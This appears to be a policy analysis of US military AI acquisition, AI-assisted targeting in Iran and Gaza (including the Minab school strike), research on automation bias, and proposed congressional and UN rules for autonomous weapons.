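The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and fixing them. The Army also said it had mitigated the problems "immediately". Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These replies are plausible for an early prototype, but the public evidence that the Army fixed the network comes mainly from the Army and its contractor.

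Toh and Ayoub treat the memo as a sign that the military is already giving up control. It also shows that an Army official examined a new system within weeks and described its faults bluntly. The memo was about security, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI makes bad recommendations.

The Army has since described a stricter process. Officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defenses during tests over the past year.

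Anduril and Lockheed ran prototypes in parallel, each with a different Army division. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the network's common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and that Lockheed will help implement Anduril's product. Soldiers in a later exercise generally found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. The trial gave the Army a choice between suppliers, but the Army's bargaining position may weaken as more units adopt Anduril's software.

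### The case for speed

On 7 November 2025, Hegseth ordered the overhaul of weapons buying that also reduced test oversight. In the accompanying strategy, the Pentagon called for a "wartime footing" and blamed the 1962 act for slowing contracts. It promised to apply the act less often, leaving the "competitive pressures of the market" to control cost and quality.

Critics of the act say its paperwork discourages new companies, which may never have had to calculate the cost of training staff or writing software the way the government wants. Toh and Ayoub reply that honest companies already track most of these costs and can charge the government for compliance work. This reply is more convincing for Lockheed, which has a large compliance staff, than for a start-up with 40 employees.

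Sankar argues more broadly that excessive regulation and bureaucracy have already left the West unable to deter Beijing. Palantir, where he is chief technology officer, would profit from looser rules, but that doesn't make him wrong. If a rival can update its drones every month while the United States takes two years to sign a contract, careful buying could leave American troops with obsolete equipment.

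Hegseth's appeal to the market is less convincing for a product like Maven, because competition can't hold down the price of something only one company sells. Abou-Elias and Hartung argue in *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (2026) that the administration's approach will remove checks against "shoddy work and price gouging", though they consider the existing checks inadequate too.

### GAO's evidence on both sides

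GAO's April 2026 study is a useful test of these arguments because it looked at actual purchases. The auditors examined 13 AI projects and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies. Only four of the projects were at the Pentagon, and GAO warns that the sample can't represent AI buying as a whole.

The study supports the complaint about delay. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said traditional buying was too slow for AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a standard contract could take two years to award, and blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can last a year. They did not mention certified cost data, so cutting the 1962 act might not save much of that time.

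The Pentagon first funded the Maven program without clear written requirements because it wanted the software as quickly as possible. As a result, officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the program needed. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

Price is also a problem. The Army wanted AI to help aim the weapons of a new infantry vehicle and received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It turned them down and is looking for cheaper licenses. The episode supports Toh and Ayoub's concern about overcharging, but also shows that officials can reject a bad offer.

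GAO agrees with the Brennan Center that other transaction agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. But ordinary contracts can also leave out important protections. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, short of time, bought AI for disaster planning through an existing contract and then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the software after the award. An other transaction agreement with a clear right to test would have served it better. Because the terms of these agreements are flexible, a company can keep its code secret, but a determined buyer can also ask to see it. Toh and Ayoub's advice to negotiate data rights under existing powers may therefore do more for safety than their proposals on pricing.

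The Maven program later managed to buy quickly without committing itself too early by giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before making larger purchases. It also brought software engineers and testers into buying decisions and wrote more specific terms on data rights. But the Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to record such lessons, and staff told the auditors that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect the lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies.

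## AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza

The war with Iran was the first in which the US military used generative AI on a large scale to choose targets and plan strikes, according to The Decoder. Toh and Ayoub's wartime evidence came mostly from Israel's earlier use of AI in Gaza.

### From raw data to a strike

The Maven Smart System combines data and searches it for possible targets, such as a missile launcher parked under trees. In a March video described by ABC17 News, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, showed Maven moving a possible target into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

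Maven can also rank targets and suggest how to attack them, accounting for fuel and munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that planners click, drag and drop to do work that once took hours or days. A person then has to approve the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

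The amount of checking before that decision depends on the kind of target. Central Command has compiled a list of fixed sites in Iran over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and reviewers look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A launcher that Maven detects during the war hasn't been through this process, so more depends on what people can check in the next few minutes.

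Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven differ. Albergotti describes a fairly modest job, scanning and summarizing documents. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. According to the Washington Post's sources, Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

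The Post's phrase does not specify which part of the software did what. Claude is one component of Maven, and Defense One (2026) cautions against describing the whole system as Claude. Other software in Maven could have found a launcher in an image while Claude summarized the reports about it. None of these accounts describes Claude approving a strike.

### Where "1,000 targets a day" comes from

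The figure comes from a Washington Post story of 4 March, which reported that the US military used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The News summarized the story in *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

The Post's figure of 1,000 was for targets struck on one day, and its sources said that Maven had suggested "hundreds". Many of the others had probably been on Central Command's list for years. Later writers changed the claim. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used AI to "generate and prioritize" the 1,000 targets. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, write that the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets per day.

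The pace also fell after the first day. The Washington Post (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. They also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book *Project Maven*. That is far more than US forces struck on any reported day in Iran, so it presumably refers to how many targets the system can process.

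Even 340 a day is fast. Shoker and Dorsey note that US forces carried out more strikes in the first 100 hours of the Iran campaign than in the first six months of the one against the Islamic State.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars cites an Iranian report that the first impact was at 11:20. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that three missiles struck in quick succession when between 170 and 264 students were there. Amnesty International confirmed the air strike from video, satellite images and interviews, and says that girls and boys studied on separate floors.

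The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children, while Amnesty put the number of children at over 100. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, Defense One gave a total of 175, and Albergotti gave more than 150. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched some names on the casualty lists to body bags and caskets, which is good evidence that those people died but can't confirm a total. Even the lowest of these counts would make this one of the deadliest known incidents for civilians in the war.

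### What went wrong

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had meant to hit the base and had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Post reported that the school was on the target list as a factory.

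The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was old and needed checking again. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

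If this is right, commanders had a warning and time to act on it, so the strike was more than an unlucky result of old records. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and its own entrance, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Checking one building would have been easy, but checking every old entry before the first wave might have delayed the attack, which commanders presumably wanted to avoid.

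An officer from outside Central Command investigated and submitted a report in April. Central Command still had it in July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not been ordered to carry out the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said that the independent investigation replaced this review and that the delay came from failures going back years. Another source said the investigation and the review could have run at the same time. During the delay, Central Command restricted access to the interviews while officers who might have learned from them were still ordering strikes.

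President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." An unnamed official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) similarly claimed that US officials knew within hours. PressTV is Iranian state media, so its account of an unpublished American investigation needs confirmation. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

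### Whether AI played a part at Minab

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target or supplied the wrong data. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* blamed a common human error and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, agreed. They said the compound was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also concluded that Claude was probably not the main cause.

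Most of the sources for this evidence are anonymous, and some may want to protect Maven. Even if AI was "unlikely to have caused the error," Maven might have ranked the compound or matched it with a missile after people had already put the wrong building on the list.

AI could have contributed indirectly by letting commanders plan more strikes at once, leaving less time for each check. But the accounts of the bypassed alerts attribute the rush to the start of the war, not to AI, and commanders also rushed in wars before Maven existed.

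In CNN's account of the Minab strike, software warned that the data were old and people overrode the warning, which is the opposite of the automation bias that critics use the strike to illustrate. The strike is better evidence for the Brennan Center's other concern, that the Pentagon had too few people whose job was to question a target. This is still an inference, since nobody has shown that a full civilian-harm team would have reviewed this compound.

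### One inquiry for 13,629 munitions

In May, Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "There is one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions." That investigation was into Minab, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

These figures do not establish an error rate of one in 13,629, because a munition is a single bomb or missile and one target may take several. Cooper's count of active investigations also covers only what the military has decided to examine, so it would omit a strike that killed a family if nobody had opened an inquiry.

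Airwars recorded reports of civilian harm every day from 28 February to the first ceasefire on 8 April. Shoker and Dorsey cite its count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the first 40 days. The figure covers the war as a whole, and Israeli strikes may account for many of the deaths. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that Minab was the only American strike worth investigating.

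Central Command is also slow to finish the cases it does open. In the summer of 2026, it was still reviewing 15 from its spring 2025 campaign in Yemen, according to two government officials who described the Pentagon's annual casualty report to The Intercept. With one civilian-harm specialist left, the command may take years to review the cases from Iran.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, such as a house militants might be using as a headquarters. Lavender uses data about people's communications and contacts to rate how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

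Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

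According to these officers, the military began relying on the list after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct. Responsible Statecraft writes that Israeli forces largely ignored the remaining 10 percent. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list had no real link to an armed group, or only a loose one, though the military didn't necessarily attack all of them.

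Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system, the Gospel, produced 100 a day. The military has said that the Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is reassuring if the analyst works independently, but if the analyst sees the recommendation first, it could just as easily mean that the analyst deferred to the machine.

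In its reply to the investigation, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied carrying out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians.

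The two sides agree that people approved the targets but disagree about how carefully they did so. The officers were anonymous, but there were six of them and they gave specific details. The military cited its directives, which set out what analysts should have done but don't show how long they spent on each name. The military has not published logs of the approvals, which could settle the question.

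Lavender's error rate also explains only part of the harm. The officers said that early in the war, commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Even a perfectly accurate target list would not have protected those civilians. Toh and Ayoub's comparison is therefore a useful warning about hurried approval, but it can't be used to predict how many civilians American software would endanger under different rules.

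### Why people defer to software

Psychologists have measured automation bias for decades. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid was usually right, but only the gauges were completely reliable.

Students with the aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students using the gauges alone noticed 97 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. An officer checking Maven's output could make either kind of mistake, overlooking a clinic because no warning appeared or accepting a false label despite a clear picture.

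Students in a simulator had little at stake, and trained officers may be more careful. A 2024 study by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who explained the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were most likely to defer to it, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them trust Maven too much.

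Neither experiment tested people using Maven, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one that did. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such tests should include the operators, command structure and time pressure, because a model that does well on its own may do worse when people have seconds to judge thousands of outputs.

Congress heard a similar argument on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but doesn't write legislation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time someone has to intervene. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch,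 the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a company that sells targeting software, so members did not hear from anyone who could say how much time reviewers actually have.

### What a small error rate means at this pace

A simple calculation shows why the quality of review matters so much. If software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, the number of mistakes that remain is:

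N × e × (1 − c)

The rates in this table are illustrative, since nobody outside the military knows the real ones.

| | 1,000 proposed targets | 13,000 proposed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review, at a 1 percent error rate | 10 | 130 |
| Left if reviewers catch half | 5 | 65 |
| Left if reviewers catch nine tenths | 1 | 13 |

At 1,000 targets a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean reviewers see ten wrong targets a day. Some would be empty buildings, but one could be a school. At the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, reviewers would see 100 wrong targets a day.

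Faster targeting can increase mistakes both by adding targets and by leaving reviewers less time to check each one. Suppose 1 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and a team reviews 200 a day and catches 90 percent of the errors. On average, one wrong target gets through every five days. If software raises the number of targets fivefold, to 1,000 a day, and the hurried team catches only half of the errors, five wrong targets get through every day, 25 times as many as before.

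More reviewers would help. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in under six hours.

The formula assumes that errors are unrelated, but Minab is a reason to doubt that. One neglected database can contain hundreds of outdated entries, and reviewers who rely on it will miss them all.

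### The case that AI can spare civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue that people miss information without it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was wrong.

Minab is better evidence for this argument than for the case against AI. Software could compare old and new images of every site on the list, search business listings for schools and clinics, and connect an analyst's note to the right entry. Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would be unlikely to make the error that people made. That is plausible for a system that searches the web and recent imagery, but not for one that uses only the official database.

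Having such tools may also raise the legal standard. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a military can be legally expected to take an extra precaution when technology makes it feasible. An army that can scan thousands of sites for schools overnight has a weaker excuse if it bombs one.

But they also find little public evidence that AI has reduced civilian casualties overall. Better accuracy alone might not reduce them, because the total also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halved the deaths per strike but commanders carried out three times as many strikes, deaths would rise by half.

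The military could test reviewers by adding known errors, such as a clinic with a false label, to their queues and measuring how many they catch at different speeds. It could also compare strikes with and without AI on similar targets in similar places, counting civilian deaths per strike and in total. It would also need to count the targets that AI helped reviewers reject, because casualty records don't include places, such as schools, that were never bombed.

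All of this requires knowing which strikes involved AI. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. A log of what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer took would let the Pentagon determine this for future strikes, and would be useful to both Maven's defenders and its critics.

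## Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

In 2026, after the Brennan Center published its report, senators introduced three bills that would require the Pentagon to keep logs of AI-assisted targeting. None of the bills explicitly requires a record of how long a reviewer spent on each target. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) counts them among the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI.

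### The recommendations and the bills

Toh and Ayoub make five main recommendations on safety. They want the Pentagon to expand the testing office's work on AI, including semi-autonomous weapons, and to keep publishing the office's yearly reports. They want the White House to allow waivers under NSM-25 only for specific and serious national security concerns, for a year at most, and with a plan for bringing the system into compliance. They also want Congress to specify how weapons must allow for human judgment and ban those that can't, to restrict "urgent military need" waivers to genuine emergencies, and to require yearly reports on the risks of military AI.

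Four bills, all by Democrats, cover much of this. The oldest is Senator Peter Welch's, which his office summarized in *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024). The others are Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697).

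| Recommendation | Closest bill | How the bill compares |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the testing office | None | Kelly's and Schiff's bills give the office more work but no more staff |
| Narrow the waivers in NSM-25 | None directly | Gillibrand's bill would put similar safeguards into law for the Pentagon, with no general waiver |
| Define the human judgment required | Kelly's | It has a definition, but with large qualifications |
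| Limit "urgent military need" waivers | Schiff's | It goes further and has no such waiver |
| Send Congress risk reports | Welch's | It does this, and Toh and Ayoub call it a starting point |

The report also recommends a GAO review of the Pentagon's privacy safeguards for AI, a ban on government purchases of personal data that the law would otherwise protect, and a commission on the risks of using the same AI models for commercial and military work.

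### Welch's risk reports

The AWARE Act would require the Pentagon to assess its AI-enabled weapons, targeting tools and decision-support systems every year, so it would cover Maven as well as drones. According to ExecutiveGov, the assessments would consider bias, cybersecurity, privacy, dependability, the risk of civilian harm and any tendency to escalate a conflict. The Pentagon would record the results in a "risk ledger", noting which systems foreign governments had used or received. The ledger would be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified appendix for the rest.

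The Act relies on disclosure. A poor assessment might embarrass the Pentagon or prompt a hearing, but the military could keep using the system.

Welch introduced the bill in October 2024, and that version expired when the Congress ended in January 2025. He also proposed the assessments as an amendment to the NDAA, according to his office. The Brennan Center had endorsed the Act as "an important first step".

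### Kelly's certificate from the testing office

Kelly's bill would require the defense secretary to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. They would have to understand the situation in which they used the weapon, and be able to supervise or stop it and make sure it complied with the law.

This is clearer than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill weakens it. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build the hunting drone to fly without a radio link and then argue that a stop button wasn't appropriate for that design.

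The rule on fielding is stricter. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that can select and strike targets without human supervision, the testing office's director would have to certify it. Independent testers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon, and the office would need to see new tests after any significant software update. The bill has no waiver, but it protects supervised defenses against incoming threats.

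The testing office is the weak point. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If the office had to certify every such weapon with so little money, certification would either delay good weapons or become a formality.

Kelly's proposal would also create a central record of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting, and let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Both would have been useful after the Navy's drone boats stopped in 2025, when four sailors complained about safety. The committees would receive classified briefings about the record twice a year.

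### Gillibrand's ban and its exceptions

Gillibrand's bill is the strictest on autonomous weapons and would help most in cases like the clinic that Maven mistook for a weapons store. It classes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence". Before the military used such software in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing and make sure that the Pentagon had tested it realistically, documented its known failures, trained its users and arranged to keep logs. However, the bill softens these requirements with the phrase "as appropriate to the application".

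The defense secretary would notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours afterward but could not skip the safeguards.

The bill would also require developers of the most capable models to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a stolen model or tampered training data, and within seven days about a serious vulnerability or newly discovered dangerous behavior. This requirement would be stronger than the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, which vendors could fill in with vague answers.

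The bill would generally ban autonomous weapons. The main exceptions are for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Unlike the directive, the bill has no general exception for defending unmanned vehicles. It allows semi-autonomous weapons as long as they have no mode meant for autonomous use. Thirty days before fielding an excepted system, the secretary would have to certify to Congress that it met the bill's conditions.

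The Pentagon could therefore field the drone with only its "confirm" setting, but the "hunt" setting would need Congress's approval. The secretary would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon couldn't do the job, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours and forbids amendments, to stop opponents from delaying a vote indefinitely. Each authorization would last three years.

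### Schiff's accountable commander

Schiff's bill would require the secretary to identify, for each engagement or class of engagements, a commander who is accountable for unlawful harm under military and international law, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. This would help investigators, who would otherwise have to sort out responsibility among testers, programmers and operators. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, which, read literally, could mean a four-star general who did not know about the strike.

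The bill would write the directive's two senior reviews into law, with no waiver for urgent need. It would also close the directive's gap for drones with a hidden hunting mode by exempting semi-autonomous drones from review only if they could not act autonomously.

Under his most restrictive rule, an unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operator could not select new targets, though it could finish attacking one that a person had already chosen. This conflicts with the Pentagon's plans for drones that keep striking after losing contact. The rule would hamper the military most in a war with heavy jamming, when nobody could call a drone back either.

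The bill would require weapons to be tested with a realistic civilian presence no matter how the Pentagon bought them, including through a fast-track program. But the bill is about weapons, and many of its other requirements don't apply to a system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so Maven would seem to fall mostly outside it.

Some of the drafting needs work. An exception for urgent defenses covers systems that stop incoming missiles "or unmanned aircraft systems". The sponsors presumably meant defenses against drones, but the layout of the text exempts the drones themselves in some circumstances. The enforcement provisions also seem to conflict. Within a year of enactment, the secretary would have to review every covered weapon in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that didn't comply. Under another section, however, the secretary would report the justification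 for continuing to field noncompliant weapons.

None of the three 2026 bills sets a penalty for officials who break the rules or gives injured civilians a right to sue. Congress would have to enforce the rules through hearings, budgets and its control over new weapons.

### What the 2026 law already requires

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, according to Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Besides the notices of waivers for autonomous weapons, the act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption. Basumallik and colleagues describe four that relate to oversight or testing.

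| What the Pentagon must do | Deadlines |
|---|---|
| Set up a team to write standards for assessing AI models, then assess its major systems | Team by 1 June 2026; standards by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| Set up a senior committee on advanced AI, including AI as capable as people | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 |
| Write security rules for AI and apply them to contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
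| Set up a task force on isolated computing environments for trying out AI | Task force by 1 April 2026; briefing by 1 August 2026 |

The assessments are the closest equivalent in current law to the risk reports that Toh and Ayoub want. Congress let the team decide how well a model must perform, and the team has until 2028 to finish assessing systems that may change several times before then. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 department users a year. Maven is used across the military services and should qualify, but a targeting program for 40 special operations analysts might not, even if its mistakes were just as deadly.

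The senior committee has no staff or budget of its own. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had written to Hegseth in March to ask about its plans.

### The Senate and House versions for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June. Much of the text on autonomous weapons comes from a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also includes language from Kelly's bill, such as the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

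Section 1647 would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the Pentagon would sort these systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need to limit the risks to troops and civilians. It would have to test them in realistic conditions, train operators to question and override their output, and record their failures. The draft would also put the directive's senior reviews into law. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that it doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip those reviews by citing "urgent military need."

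Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the draft sound tougher than it is. The draft bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons and to track or profile people in the United States. But it bans autonomous lethal force only when used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon already argues that a commander can supply that judgment before launch, so the hunting drone could still be legal. Liang writes that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

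These three bans match those in Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. Her bill would let the defense secretary waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a weapon that made no more errors than a human operator doing a similar job. The Senate draft is stricter because it drops the waiver. But the comparison with a human operator is a useful test, and Congress could have kept it as a condition for fielding any such weapon.

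The House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update Directive 3000.09 to cover subjects including testing, training, human intervention and audits. The update would also have to cover AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. That would bring Maven under the directive for the first time, although the Pentagon would still decide how strict the rules are. Another section would order the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for unmanned systems, requiring only that it comply with "safety and legal requirements".

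Both committees' drafts include provisions to promote competition among AI suppliers. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the Senate draft would also have the Pentagon review and verify AI models and assess their effects on privacy. Both drafts provide for reporting AI failures, which could help buyers avoid products that have already failed elsewhere.

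Civilian harm gets less attention. Kelly's bill would create a civilian-harm office under the defense secretary, so the Army could no longer propose closing the main one, but Just Security mentions no such office in its account of the two NDAA versions. Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians before the military uses it. Schiff's bill would require twice-yearly reports on serious AI incidents, including civilian deaths, with recommendations for preventing more, so Just Security's claim that the bills don't deal with the response to such harm is slightly too broad. However, Schiff's bill wouldn't require an investigation of each strike or payments to victims' families.

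### Where the 2027 act stands

As of early December 2026, the 2027 NDAA does not appear to have become law. Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. The AI safeguards stalled because Senate Democrats and most House Democrats objected to the war with Iran.

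House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, to the bill before sending it to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for that act, while Trump said he wouldn't sign other legislation until he received it.

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging lawmakers on 22 October to include AI safeguards. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

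Negotiators often finish the NDAA in December, so a compromise is still possible. If this Congress ends in early January without passing the bill, the new one will have to start again. Democrats, who wrote most of these proposals, will then control Congress, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Objections and replies

The Pentagon mainly objects that such limits would slow it down while China and Russia move ahead. A senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to the radio station WCBM. Hegseth's January strategy states that "speed wins". Toh and Ayoub reply that rules can encourage adoption, because soldiers and the public are more likely to trust tested AI.

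Which side is right depends on the rule. A yearly risk report or a 15-day notice would hardly delay a weapon that takes years to develop. Requiring an act of Congress for each type of hunting drone could seriously handicap the military if an enemy changed its tactics within weeks, even with Gillibrand's limits on debate. Kelly's requirement for new tests after significant software updates falls in between, and the delay would depend mostly on how many testers the Pentagon employed. The 2026 law's security rules for AI already require the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the risks it would avoid.

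Opponents can also argue that existing rules are enough. Directive 3000.09 already requires testing and senior review, and the law of war applies whether or not a weapon uses AI. But the executive branch can rewrite a directive without a vote, and in June Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite this one. A law would be harder to weaken, but also harder to fix if technology made it obsolete, which is a good reason to be careful with detailed design rules. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting a strict law expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revise or renew it.

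The law of war is a weaker substitute. It forbids attacks on civilians, but it doesn't specify how many tests a targeting program must pass or require the Pentagon to report the results to Congress.

### The United Nations talks

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

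The United States had proposed a slower process, with five years of work toward a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either country can block a treaty because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The convention has produced binding rules before, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, but few armed forces depended on those lasers. The Pentagon, by contrast, has asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones and other autonomous systems.

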